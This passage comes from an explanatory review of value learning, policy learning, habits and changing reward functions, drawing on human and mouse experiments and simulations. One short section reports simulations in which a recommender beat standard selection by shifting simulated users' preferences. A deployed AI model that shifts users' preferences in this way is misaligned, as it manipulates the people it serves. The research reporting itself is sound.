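| Option B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +1 |

An experimenter now offers A and B together for the first time. With β = 3, the value-based learner picks A with probability 0.89, while the policy-based learner picks B with probability 0.88, although B brings less than a quarter of the reward. The policy-based prediction assumes that action tendencies attach to individual options and so carry over to new pairs. A learner that had only acquired a response to each pair as a whole would have no learned response to the new pair.

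People can make choices like the policy-based learner's. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. After each choice, they saw the outcomes of both options in the pair. The experimenters then mixed the pairs. When participants had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, even though it could bring only punishment and the other sometimes brought rewards. They had learned to favour the punishing option over the one it was first paired with.

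Hayden and Niv also cite a 2011 experiment in which Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw showed people the outcomes of both options after every choice. Someone tracking values would update each option's value using only that option's outcome. Participants' choices, and the error signals in their basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), suggested instead that they strengthened their tendency to choose one option whenever they weakened their tendency to choose the other.

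Defenders of learned values reply that people may store values relative to their context. One version subtracts the average reward of the pair, which is 0.95 for A's pair and 0.15 for B's, so A gets a value of −0.05 and B gets +0.05. Another version rescales each pair to run from 0 to 1, so A gets 0 and B gets 1. In both versions, a value-based learner also picks B. A reviewer's comment published with *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* traces the use of such reference points in learning models to Palminteri's 2015 experiment, so both sides appeal to the same result. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) address which formula describes the rescaling. Hayden and Niv concede that rescaled values can explain several related effects of context.

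The experiments therefore count against a learner that stores each option's reward on an absolute scale, but they don't settle whether people store tendencies or relative values. On either account, a person who has held the worse of two good jobs might later choose the better of two bad jobs over it. Larger sets of options might help distinguish the two accounts. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy-based learner may end up always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, which don't show that the fourth is just as good. Rescaled values would be equal for the third and fourth actions.

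### Dopamine as a control on the speed of learning

In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) followed thirsty mice from their first experience of a task. A half-second tone sounded, and a drop of sweetened water arrived one second after it ended, whatever the mouse did. The mice still became faster at collecting the water, partly by licking in advance and partly by reacting more quickly when it came. The researchers fitted a value-learning model and a policy-learning model with equal numbers of free parameters, and the policy-learning model fitted the behaviour of the nine mice significantly better.

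Coddington and colleagues found that mice with the largest dopamine responses to the first drops of water showed the least preparation at the end of training (correlation −0.85). If dopamine carried the error that drives learning, these mice should have learned more. The researchers propose that dopamine sets how much a mouse learns from a trial, while a separate signal sets the direction of learning. In their model, this second signal compares how fast the mouse collected the water with how fast its current policy would be expected to collect it.

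They tested the idea by using light to stimulate dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked in advance, and six others only on trials when they hadn't. If dopamine strengthened whatever the animal had just done, the first group should have come to lick more. Instead, it licked less, and the second group licked more. According to the model, a mouse that licks in advance is already close to its best speed, so most of its surprises are bad, and learning faster from them reduces its licking. A mouse that hasn't licked is more likely to be pleasantly surprised, so faster learning increases its licking.

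Stimulation several times stronger than the natural response had the opposite effect on the first kind of trial. Mice licked more, and their dopamine neurons responded more to the tone, much as a value-learning account would predict. Stimulation of that strength is common in the field, so some of the evidence that dopamine teaches values may come from surges that ordinary rewards never produce. The groups were small, though, and the result comes from one task in which the animals couldn't affect whether they were rewarded. The result supports policy learning, but it counts against the idea that dopamine simply strengthens the last action as much as it counts against the idea that dopamine updates a value.

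### Habits without values

Reward may not be necessary for every change in a tendency. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) recalls that Thorndike stated a less famous law beside the law of effect. His law of exercise held that people tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned this idea into a model in *Habits without values* (2019). Write K for the strength of a habit in a given situation. A simple rule of the kind they propose is

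K ← K + α(a − K)

where a is 1 if the person took the action and 0 if she did something else. No reward appears in the equation. With α = 0.1, three looks at her phone in a queue would raise Ruth's K from 0 to 0.27. Ten more looks that found nothing would cut a learned value almost to zero, but they would raise K to 0.75, because she looked.

A rule like this doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so the model combines it with a goal-directed system that learns values. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe how control passes from the goal-directed system to the habit system. The goal-directed system picks actions for the reward it expects. The habit system is updated by every action, whichever system chose it, so it gradually comes to favour what the goal-directed system has been choosing. In one simulation,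 action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and after 1,000 trials the two swapped. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

The model reproduces the persistence of well-practised actions after devaluation. It also explains *perseveration*, the tendency to repeat a past choice whatever its outcome, as the same process acting over a few trials. Under this model, the devaluation test can't show that a persistent action came from model-free learning, because repetition could have built it without reward.

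The bracket in the habit rule is an *action prediction error*, the difference between what an animal did and how strongly the situation predicted that action. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found such a signal in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a left or right port for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded side of the brain, but barely responded to the reward. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and it was smaller when a mouse had just made the same response to the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the movement stayed the same but became less predictable, and the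 signal grew again.

Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated dopamine release there as the mice made certain choices. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the matching side. The stimulation didn't bias their choices on the stimulated trials, which suggests that they learned the bias. Stimulation at the outcome had no such effect, and the mice didn't prefer a place where they received it, so it doesn't seem to have worked as a reward.

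Action prediction errors could not have taught the task alone. In the researchers' simulations, a learner that used only these errors began by choosing at random and then kept repeating its random choices. Adding them to a reward-driven learner made learning faster and the result more stable. The timing of learning in real mice fits these results. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and had a consistent effect only once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time. One complication is that dopamine in the same region also responds to threats, possibly through a different set of neurons.

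Evidence that repetition builds habits in people is mixed. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants made a response independently of its value. Choosing a response more often during training led to a stronger habit at test, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures. But *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that extra repetition did not make responses more habitual, though participants reported that the responses felt more automatic, and those who reported this made more slips. The study suggests that a measurable effect may take weeks or months of repetition, which few laboratory experiments allow.

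### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (2022), in *The shard theory of human values*, extend the idea from simple actions to what people care about. They wrote for researchers studying how learning could give an AI system values, and used people as the only available example. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that similar past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. In shard theory, a person's values are these influences, which need not contain any estimate of reward.

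Pope and Turner give the example of a small child and juice. Sugar on the tongue triggers a reward signal, which strengthens whatever in the child's brain led to drinking, such as reaching for a juice pouch she can see. As she learns to predict the world around her, she also learns that there is juice in the kitchen. The influence that once made her reach can now make her favour a plan to walk there. Rewards in many situations give her many such influences, called shards, which make her more or less likely to choose the plans she considers.

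On this account, reward comes after a decision and strengthens the thoughts that produced it, so people don't automatically come to aim at reward. A child whose thoughts about juice led to reward comes to seek juice. She would come to seek reward itself only if thoughts about reward had often led to it. An adult can therefore turn down a drug she knows would be intensely rewarding, because she judges the plan by how it would affect the family and work she already cares about. After taking it a few times, she might develop a new shard, or learned drive, that favors taking it. The theory also predicts that values depend on context. A man might wade into a pond to save a drowning child but ignore an appeal for children abroad, because only the first situation resembles those in which he learned to help.

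The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in the same year that human values are heritable. Twin studies find that genetic differences account for a good part of the variation in traits such as political and religious attitudes, and the heritability of many traits rises with age. If values came from each person's history of rewards, one might expect the influence of genes to fade as that history grew longer. Defenders can reply that genes may work through learning. Genes affect what a person finds rewarding, how fast she learns and how other people treat her, and adults have more freedom than children to choose surroundings that suit their temperament. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, and doesn't show whether genes act through learning. The reply is sound, but it relies heavily on inherited differences in what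 people find rewarding, and shard theory doesn't specify which differences should lead to which values.

The theory is also hard to test, because a defender can explain anything a person does by supposing a shard that some forgotten reward built. The theory does predict that behavior depends on context, but so do other theories, including any in which people attend to one feature of a choice at a time. Pope and Turner describe the theory in words, without equations like those that Coddington and colleagues used to compare two models on the same mice.

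Another objection is that animals learn a good deal without reward. In *sensory preconditioning*, a rat encounters two neutral cues, one after the other, and later learns that the second leads to food. It then responds to the first cue too, although food has never followed it. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats during such a task. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and reward, and in the final test it reflected the value the rats had inferred for the first cue. Shard theory can accommodate the first stage, in which the rat links the two cues, because it treats learning to predict the world as separate from learning what to pursue. The later response to the first cue is harder to explain if the rat has only trained action tendencies, because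 no response to that cue has ever been rewarded.

Habits that grow by repetition are harder for shard theory to explain, because reward isn't what strengthens them. Its defenders could say that reward determines which actions a person repeats in the first place, as it does in Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations. But a habit could still become stronger than the rewards that started it would predict, and two people with the same rewards could end up with habits of different strength.

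### Whether policy learning is free of values

Fox and Loewenstein object to the claim that policy-gradient models do away with value, because these models act without stored values but still need to estimate value in order to learn. They see value-based models as the reverse case, with no stored policy and a need to derive one from values before each action. Both kinds of learner evaluate their behaviour and then improve it, but they differ in whether they store the policy or the values from one occasion to the next.

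The policy-based models of animals still rely on expectations. Hayden and Niv's main example is the *actor-critic*, in which one part (the actor) holds action tendencies and another (the critic) stores a value for each situation, which is the reward expected there, but no values for single actions. The error signal in Coddington and colleagues' model compares performance with an expectation. The pure habit rule needs no expectation of reward because it doesn't use reward at all, but without reward it can't learn which actions are worth doing.

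Fox and Loewenstein also question whether policy-based models are simpler. These models usually have fewer parameters to fit, but they may require the person to remember more. If the loss from Ruth's looks at her phone comes only in the evening, the usual policy-gradient learner has to remember every look until then to attribute the loss to it. A temporal-difference learner can forget each step once it has updated its values, but it needs stronger assumptions about the world, chiefly that the present situation contains everything relevant to what comes next.

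The two methods generally arrive at the same best policy, and theorists can sometimes map the course of learning in one onto the other. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that the choice between them matters less than their shared assumption that the learner maximises expected reward, discounts later rewards at a constant rate and is not averse to risk. Researchers have challenged each part of that assumption for people and animals, and without it value in the standard sense may not exist. Both methods also take the reward function as given, so neither can explain how Ruth might come to care about approval she was once indifferent to.

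## The view that what people find rewarding itself changes

Suppose Ruth didn't care about strangers' approval in winter, but by summer she checks her phone for it. A model with a fixed reward function can explain this only if approval tended to be followed by something she already found rewarding, such as invitations. The alternative is that her reward function has changed, so that the same ten likes that gave her no reward in January are now rewarding in themselves.

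A model in which the reward function changes needs an equation for what changes it and how fast, in addition to its rule for updating values or action tendencies. Modellers have tried making the reward function depend on bodily need, past expectations, comparison with a standard, or repeated exposure.

### Reward that depends on need

A glass of water is worth more to a thirsty person than to someone who has just drunk two. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to a set point. Write h for the body's water level, h* for the set point, and D for the drive, which grows with the distance between them. In a simple version,

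D(h) = (h* − h)²

reward = D(h before drinking) − D(h after drinking)

Suppose h* is 10 and a glass of water raises the level by 2. At a level of 4, the glass cuts the drive from 36 to 16, a reward of 20. At 8, it cuts the drive from 4 to 0, a reward of 4, and at 10 it overshoots h* and gives a reward of −4. If a biscuit always gives a reward of 10, the person prefers water at a level of 4 and the biscuit at 8, without having learned anything new about either.

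The same idea can explain why salt-deprived rats immediately want salt, if they combine their memory of it with their current need, as a planner would.

Whether the reward function has changed in these cases depends on what counts as an outcome. The reward for a glass of water has changed, but the reward for a glass of water drunk at a given level of thirst is the same as before, because the set point and the formula for D haven't changed.

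### Habituation and comparison

People who move into a better flat often enjoy it for a while and then take it for granted. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), asked what use such a tendency could be, given that it makes people less happy. They simulated agents and separated two things that standard models treat as one: the score s that a designer wants the agent to collect, and the reward from which the agent learns. The reward was

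w₁s + w₂(s − Q) + w₃(s − ρ)

where Q is the agent's current value for the action it took and ρ is an aspiration level. The second term is positive only when the score beats the agent's expectation, and the third only when it beats the aspiration level. The weights lie between 0 and 1. The agent updates Q by temporal-difference learning, using this reward in place of the score.

The second term produces habituation. Suppose only this expectation term counts, with w₂ = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and Ruth moves into a flat that gives a score of 1 every day. If staying is her best option, tomorrow's value is also Q, so each day Q changes by 0.5 × (reward + 0.9Q − Q). Later she moves to a flat that gives a score of 2 but keeps her old expectations.

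| | Score | Q at the start of the day | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Day 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Day 3 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Day 4 | 1 | 0.826 | 0.174 |
| After many days | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| First day in the better flat | 2 | 0.909 | 1.091 |
| After many days there | 2 | 1.818 | 0.182 |

Habituation has an advantage when things get worse. Suppose Ruth has got used to the first flat, and then building work next door makes it worthless. Her value for staying drops from 0.909 to 0.409 in one day. If she had learned from the plain score, her value would have climbed to 10, and the first bad day would lower it only to 9.5. The habituated Ruth would start looking for another flat sooner.

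Dubey and colleagues tested this on agents in a 7-by-7 grid with walls, some squares to avoid, and one square with food worth 1. For each combination of terms, they searched for the weights and aspiration level that gave the agent the highest lifetime score. The table gives the average for the best agent of each kind.

| | Score only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
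|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made agents explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each visit to an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so squares the agent has never visited, whose value is still 0, look better than the empty ones it has visited. An agent that learns only from the score finds all empty squares equally good until it happens to reach the food. Expectation helped mainly when the food moved, for the same reason that it helped Ruth leave her flat.

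Both terms could also do harm. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would get a small positive reward in every empty square and would probably never find the food. In a larger, 13-by-13 grid, where food was harder to reach, some comparison-only agents began taking needlessly long routes to it. Eating sent them back to the start, which had acquired a very low value because their rewards there had so often fallen below their aspiration level. Adding the expectation term prevented this, as did lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life.

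These simulations show how habituation and comparison could be useful, and so why evolution might have favoured them. They don't show that people's reward functions contain either term, and other mechanisms, such as a bonus for novelty, can also make an agent explore. Habituation alone need not change anyone's preferences. Ruth may enjoy her flat less each week and still prefer it to every other flat she has lived in. Similarly, in a bandit task, the expectation term with w₂ = 1 brings the value of each option to half its score, so the better option still ranks higher.

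### How exposure could change liking

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) wrote equations for how three psychological effects change the preferences of people who use recommendation systems. They describe each item by a list of numbers v, one for each feature, and a person's preferences by a matching list p. The person's rating of an item is found by multiplying each number in v by the matching number in p, adding the results, and then adding some noise. The items never change, so p acts as a reward function, and each effect changes p in a different way.

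*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like familiar things more. It moves preferences a fraction k of the way towards whatever the person has just seen:

p ← p + k(v − p)

*Operant conditioning* is the tendency to do more of what has turned out well. The model compares the rating of the latest item with a weighted average of earlier ratings and calls the difference, after limiting its size, the surprise u. Preferences move towards the item after a pleasant surprise and towards its opposite after an unpleasant one:

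p ← p + k|u|(v − p) if u is positive

p ← p + k|u|(−v − p) if u is negative

*Hedonic adaptation* is the return of satisfaction to its usual level. It pulls preferences back to a baseline p₀, whatever the person sees:

p ← p + k(p₀ − p)

Suppose Ruth's preferences are 1 for music and −0.5 for sport, k is 0.1, and an app shows her a clip that is all sport. Under mere exposure, her liking for sport rises to −0.35. After four such clips it is just above 0, and her liking for music has fallen to 0.66, because the whole list of preferences moves towards the clip. Under operant conditioning, the result depends on her usual ratings. If they average 0, the clip disappoints her and her liking for sport falls to −0.52, but if they average −1, the same clip is a pleasant surprise and her liking rises to −0.43. Under hedonic adaptation, the clip makes no difference.

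In the experiments that Curmei and colleagues review, more exposure sometimes increased liking and sometimes decreased it. In one, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions, and each further exposure raised the attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. If modellers can choose either effect after seeing the result, their theory predicts very little, so they have to specify in advance when each applies.

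Curmei and colleagues ran their equations only on simulated users. Under mere exposure, when the recommender always chose the item with the highest predicted rating, the user came to want a single item, which the recommender showed repeatedly. Under operant conditioning, the user's enthusiasm for an item grew until expectations caught up, then collapsed into boredom, and the user later became enthusiastic about something else. The researchers found no report of such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that their formula may be at fault.

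The usual ways of judging a recommender are also less reliable when preferences change. If preferences are fixed, softmax selection gives the best possible trade-off between high ratings and variety. But when the simulation included the mere-exposure effect, a recommender that kept pushing users further in whichever direction they had just moved beat softmax on both ratings and variety by changing what users wanted. The dynamic-reward decision process is a formal model that represents this possibility explicitly, because it allows a system's actions to change a person's reward function.

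### Whether choosing changes liking

In 1956 Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the products again. Ratings of the chosen product tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one to fall. Psychologists call this the *spreading of alternatives*, and have usually explained it by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A woman who has turned down a good toaster can feel better about it by deciding that it wasn't so good. If so, how much people like a product can change without any reward from it, since they give the second rating before using it.

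Researchers repeated Brehm's result for half a century. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), then argued that the procedure can produce spreading even if nobody's liking changes. Ratings measure what people like imperfectly, and a choice gives further information about it. When experimenters group people by what they chose, they also group them by what they already liked.

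Suppose 100 people rate poster A one point above poster B. In truth, 50 of them like A two points more and the other 50 like both equally, so the ratings are right on average. The first 50 all choose A. The others choose at random, so 25 take A and 25 take B. Everyone then rates the posters again, this time accurately.

| | People | First gap in favour of the chosen poster | Second gap | Apparent spreading |
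|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 75 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Chose B | 25 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average spread is half a point, although nobody's liking changed. Experimenters often used a control group that rated the items twice without choosing, but the way they used it didn't solve the problem. About a quarter of people typically choose the item they had ranked lower. Experimenters dropped these people from the analysis but kept people like them in the control group. In the poster example, the remaining 75 people would show a spread of 0.33, and the control group would show none.

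Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by measuring spreading before participants had chosen anything, so choosing could not have caused it. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi gave a counterexample to their mathematical proof in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showing that stable preferences can also produce negative spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still judged Brehm's procedure unusable, because a sound procedure should show no change when preferences don't change.

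A better design compares people who choose after the first rating but before the second with people who choose only after both ratings. Sorting the options into chosen and rejected affects both groups' results in the same way, so if the ratings of chosen and rejected options move further apart in the first group, the difference must come from choosing. Chen and Risen found little or no effect of choosing after controlling for the artefact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled later studies whose designs avoided the artefact and concluded that a real effect remains.

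That effect is good evidence that choosing can change how people rate things, but weaker evidence that it changes their reward functions. A woman unsure whether she would enjoy a poster may reason that she must like it, since she picked it. Her estimate of the reward would then change, even if the reward she gets from looking at the poster stayed the same.

### Fixed tastes and accumulated experience

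Stigler and Becker's 1977 defence of stable tastes covers acquired tastes as well as addiction. The more a person listens to music, the more she tends to want to listen, which looks like a growing taste for it. They proposed that people have a constant taste for "music appreciation", which they produce from time spent listening and from *consumption capital*, the skill and knowledge built up by earlier listening. In the simplest version,

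appreciation = hours of listening × capital

If a year of concerts doubles Ruth's capital, an hour of music gives her twice as much appreciation, so she has reason to spend more hours listening. She still values each unit of appreciation as much as she did before.

If listening to music is an investment in capital, a person who expects to have years of listening ahead has more reason to sit through difficult music now than someone who expects to lose her hearing soon. The mere-exposure equation doesn't predict this difference, because it counts only what she has already heard. But finding that people look ahead in this way would not show that their tastes are fixed, since someone who foresaw that her tastes would change, and welcomed it, might also sit through the difficult music.

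### Reward as evidence about values

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on how AI systems could serve human values, propose a different fixed standard in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* (2024). People seem to learn about their own values much as they learn about anything else, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that reward is the evidence. The brain treats its rewards as if some consistent set of values had generated them, and tries to infer those values. On this account, most apparent changes in a person's values are changes in the brain's estimate of them.

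In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a person who thinks she values power, then gets the chance to gain some by stepping on others and feels more squeamish than she expected. If she would have felt just as squeamish at any earlier time, her values haven't changed and she was wrong about them. They allow that values do sometimes change, as in ageing and pregnancy, when the body alters a person's rewards for a long time.

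A person who treats reward as evidence of her values can also discount it. Someone disgusted by the thought of eating ant larvae may know that she has a built-in aversion to insects in her mouth. She would feel the disgust whatever her values were, so it is weak evidence of them. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to a drug rush, which a person can attribute to the drug's interference with her rewards. One reader objected that some people simply say they love the drug. Whether a person discounts the rush may depend on how she feels about being someone who takes drugs, and her friends' opinions can shape that feeling.

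Another critic saw no need for hidden values. A brain that could no longer learn would still steer its surroundings towards certain states, and the critic called those states its values. If learning started again, rewards would change which states it steered towards, and so change its values. Wentworth replied that, on his account, these were the person's current estimate of their values. The two accounts also make different predictions. If Wentworth is right, people should typically think "I thought I valued this but realised I didn't", and only rarely "I used to value this and now I don't". Wentworth conceded that asking people wouldn't settle the matter, because most don't keep careful track of the difference.

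In the discussion of *We Don't Know Our Own Values*, another critic argued that a disappointing experience teaches a person about the thing she tried but doesn't change her values. When a teenager outgrows an ideal, the critic said, her values do change, as wine does when it matures in a barrel. A defender replied that someone who has never eaten ant larvae may not like them yet, but may be disposed to come to like them in most normal circumstances. That leaves the two sides disagreeing about whether such a disposition already counts as a value. The critic's account seems more natural when different experiences would have led the same teenager to different ideals, because then there was no single ideal for her to discover.

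Values could also shift while a person is still estimating them. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) built artificial agents whose priorities drift with circumstances and which must infer their current priorities from recent events. In one example, an agent waiting for food initially gives morality a weight of 0.8 and energy a weight of 0.2. When time is short, the weights change to 0.3 for morality and 0.7 for energy, and the agent cuts the queue. These agents handled sudden changes better than agents with fixed weights. However, their training discouraged them from giving weight to goals that were out of reach, so an inferred priority could partly reflect what was attainable. The researchers did not test the model on people.

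### Telling a changed reward from a changed estimate

Choices alone can't always separate the two, and the comparison term in Dubey and colleagues' simulation provides a case where one can prove it. Take a learner that subtracts a fixed aspiration level ρ from every reward and starts with all its values at 0. Subtracting ρ at every step lowers the true value of every action by the same amount,

ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + … = ρ/(1 − γ)

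A second learner with the original rewards, but with all its values starting at ρ/(1 − γ), would therefore have the same differences between values as the first after every update. A choice rule such as the softmax depends only on those differences, so the two would behave identically for as long as the task continued. With ρ at 0.95 and γ at 0.99, the second learner's values would all start at 95. No record of the two learners' choices could show which one had an altered reward function and which had started with overoptimistic estimates.

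To tell whether a person's values have changed, Wentworth and Lorell ask which description of the person's rewards is shorter. If one set of values summarises all the rewards as briefly as two sets, one earlier and one later, only the person's estimate of their values has changed. A reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* raised the case of rats short of salt. The test favours the view that the rats valued a balanced body all along, because one rule with a set point covers their rewards whether or not they are short of salt.

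Whether a person's reward function changes depends on which descriptions of it are allowed. Suppose a woman who loves singing finds it meaningless while she is ill. She could say that illness has distorted her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is healthy. By adding enough such conditions, anyone can turn a changing reward function into a fixed one. The conditions make the description longer, but measuring how much longer would require a complete record of the person's rewards, which nobody has.

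A more practical test is to measure how someone responds to a familiar outcome when it arrives, because there is little left to estimate by then. Suppose Ruth often received ten likes in winter and felt nothing, but the same ten likes please her in summer. A correction to her estimate can't explain the difference, though the researcher would have to check that likes hadn't come to predict something else she wanted, such as invitations. If she had never received any likes in winter, she may have found out only in summer that she enjoys them. To distinguish these histories, the researcher needs to measure her response at times months apart, using a measure of reward that doesn't rely on her choices.

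## The view that memory and repetition explain the data better

If Ruth learns values or action tendencies, each rewarded look at her phone changes them slightly, and the changes add up. But she could behave in much the same way without accumulating the effects of reward. She might look because she remembers that the last look brought a message, and because she usually looks at her phone in queues. Her memory would hold one recent outcome rather than a running estimate, and her habit would depend on how often she had looked, regardless of what she found.

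Nobody disputes that memory and habit affect choices in learning experiments. Critics of reinforcement learning go further and argue that once a model includes both, gradual learning from reward adds little or nothing to its explanation of people's choices, even in the simple tasks that psychologists designed to study such learning.

### Separating memory from slow learning

*Working memory* is what people use to keep a phone number in mind while they dial it. It takes in information immediately, but it holds only a few items and soon loses them. Value learning, as researchers usually model it, is slow but can handle any number of items, because updating one value doesn't displace another. Experimenters can therefore tell the two apart by changing how many items people have to learn.

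Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used this method on seven datasets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In the main version of the task, a participant sees one picture at a time, such as a cow or an elephant, and presses one of three keys. Each picture has one correct key, and the screen shows after each press whether it was right. A block contains two to six pictures, and each picture appears 10 to 15 times. People chose almost as well as possible when a block had only two pictures, but improved gradually when it had six.

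The usual model of this task mixes two processes:

P(key) = w × P(key, from memory) + (1 − w) × P(key, from slow learning)

w = ρ × min(1, C/n)

Here n is the number of pictures, C is the number that working memory can hold, and ρ is the weight that memory gets when everything fits. If ρ is 0.9 and C is 3, memory has a weight of 0.9 with two or three pictures but only 0.45 with six. The slow process gets the remaining weight. Since 2012, Collins and others had modelled it as value learning, which seemed to explain why people improve gradually in blocks with many pictures.

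### The mistakes people repeat

The task has three keys, so each picture has two wrong keys. Suppose the left key is correct for a picture of an elephant, and a participant has wrongly pressed the middle key twice and the right key once. If she makes another mistake, which key will she press?

A value learner starts each key at 1/3, since one key in three is correct, and lowers a key's value each time pressing it fails. With a learning rate of 0.2, the middle key has lost more value than the right key, so she should now prefer the right key. A habit process moves a key's strength a fifth of the way towards 1 each time she presses it, whether or not it is correct. If the strengths also start at 1/3, the middle key is now stronger than the right key. The last column uses the softmax with β at 25, the value in Collins's models, and assumes that one process alone makes the choice.

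| | Middle key, wrong twice | Right key, wrong once | Likelier next mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 0.21 | 0.27 | Right key (79%) |
| Habit strength | 0.57 | 0.47 | Middle key (94%) |

For every mistake, Collins counted how often the participant had already made the same mistake with that picture and how often they had made the other possible mistake. In small blocks, people mostly avoided mistakes they had made before. This tendency weakened as the number of pictures grew, and it was absent from six-picture blocks in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, people in large blocks tended to repeat their errors late in learning, having made their current mistake more often than the other one.

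Carelessness can't explain this pattern, because a model with enough random pressing to produce it would make far more mistakes than people did. Letting the value learner ignore errors completely didn't help either. Working memory still guides some choices in a six-picture block and steers people away from known mistakes, so a model that combines it with a value learner still predicts some avoidance of those mistakes. The model needs something to counteract that avoidance, and a habit of repeating earlier choices does this. Models that combined working memory with a habit fitted best in all six datasets from this version of the task.

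The result also held in a version with unreliable feedback, in which the correct key brought positive feedback 92 or 77 per cent of the time. A single outcome can mislead in this version, so averaging over many outcomes is useful, and the conditions should have favoured value learning most. But this dataset had only 34 people.

In the best-fitting model for the main task, the habit can grow more slowly after a wrong press than after a correct one, but a wrong press never weakens it. Collins also tried a model that combined working memory, habit and value learning. It reproduced the pattern of mistakes but fitted no better than the model without value learning, so the data give no reason to include value learning but don't rule it out.

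### How memory and habit can imitate value learning

Collins simulated the habit process alone in a two-option bandit task, and it performed at chance. When a simple memory of each option's last outcome carried half the weight in every choice, the habit process came to favour the better option, much as a value learner would.

Habit strengths can exactly match learned values, as a small calculation shows. Suppose option A pays 1 on 80 per cent of trials and option B pays 1 on 20 per cent. A person remembers only the last outcome of each option. She picks the one that paid last time, and guesses if neither did. In the long run, she will remember only A as paying on 64 per cent of trials, neither as paying on 32 per cent, and only B as paying on 4 per cent. She picks A whenever she remembers only A as paying and on half of the trials when she guesses, which makes 64 + 16 = 80 per cent of trials.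 A habit rule that tracks how often she picks each option, like the one in *Habits without values*, will therefore give A an average strength of 0.8 and B an average strength of 0.2, which are also the average rewards that a value learner would store. The match is exact whenever the two chances of reward add up to 1.

If a person chooses by memory and repetition rather than by learned values, a value-learning model will probably still fit her choices well, and a researcher may report a learning rate for value learning that didn't happen. This error is hard to detect in tasks with two options, because there is only one wrong option on each trial and researchers can't see which mistakes a person repeats.

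Ruth's habit of looking can grow even when she finds nothing. But if she also relies on working memory, finding nothing once may be enough to discourage her from looking again for as long as she remembers it.

### A test of many update rules at once

Collins compared hand-written models, so a defender of value learning could still reply that a better update rule would have explained the data. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested a whole family of such rules together in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*.

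The researchers collected 617,871 choices from 862 people. Participants chose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points, and the average reward from each option drifted over a block of 150 trials. The researchers fitted each model to data from 80 per cent of the participants and measured how well it predicted the choices of participants not used in the fitting. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

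| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | One value per option, the usual update rule, and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice | 60.6% |
| Free-form rules | The same information, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Free-form rules with context | The values of the other options as well | 65.4% |
| Free-form rules with memory | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
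| Recurrent neural network | Anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

A *recurrent neural network* is a flexible program that predicts a sequence by adjusting an internal memory. Its score of 68.3 per cent shows that people's choices contain regularities that the standard model misses, but it doesn't show what they are. The standard model might have needed a better formula for updating values, such as one in which large rewards count for less than their size suggests.

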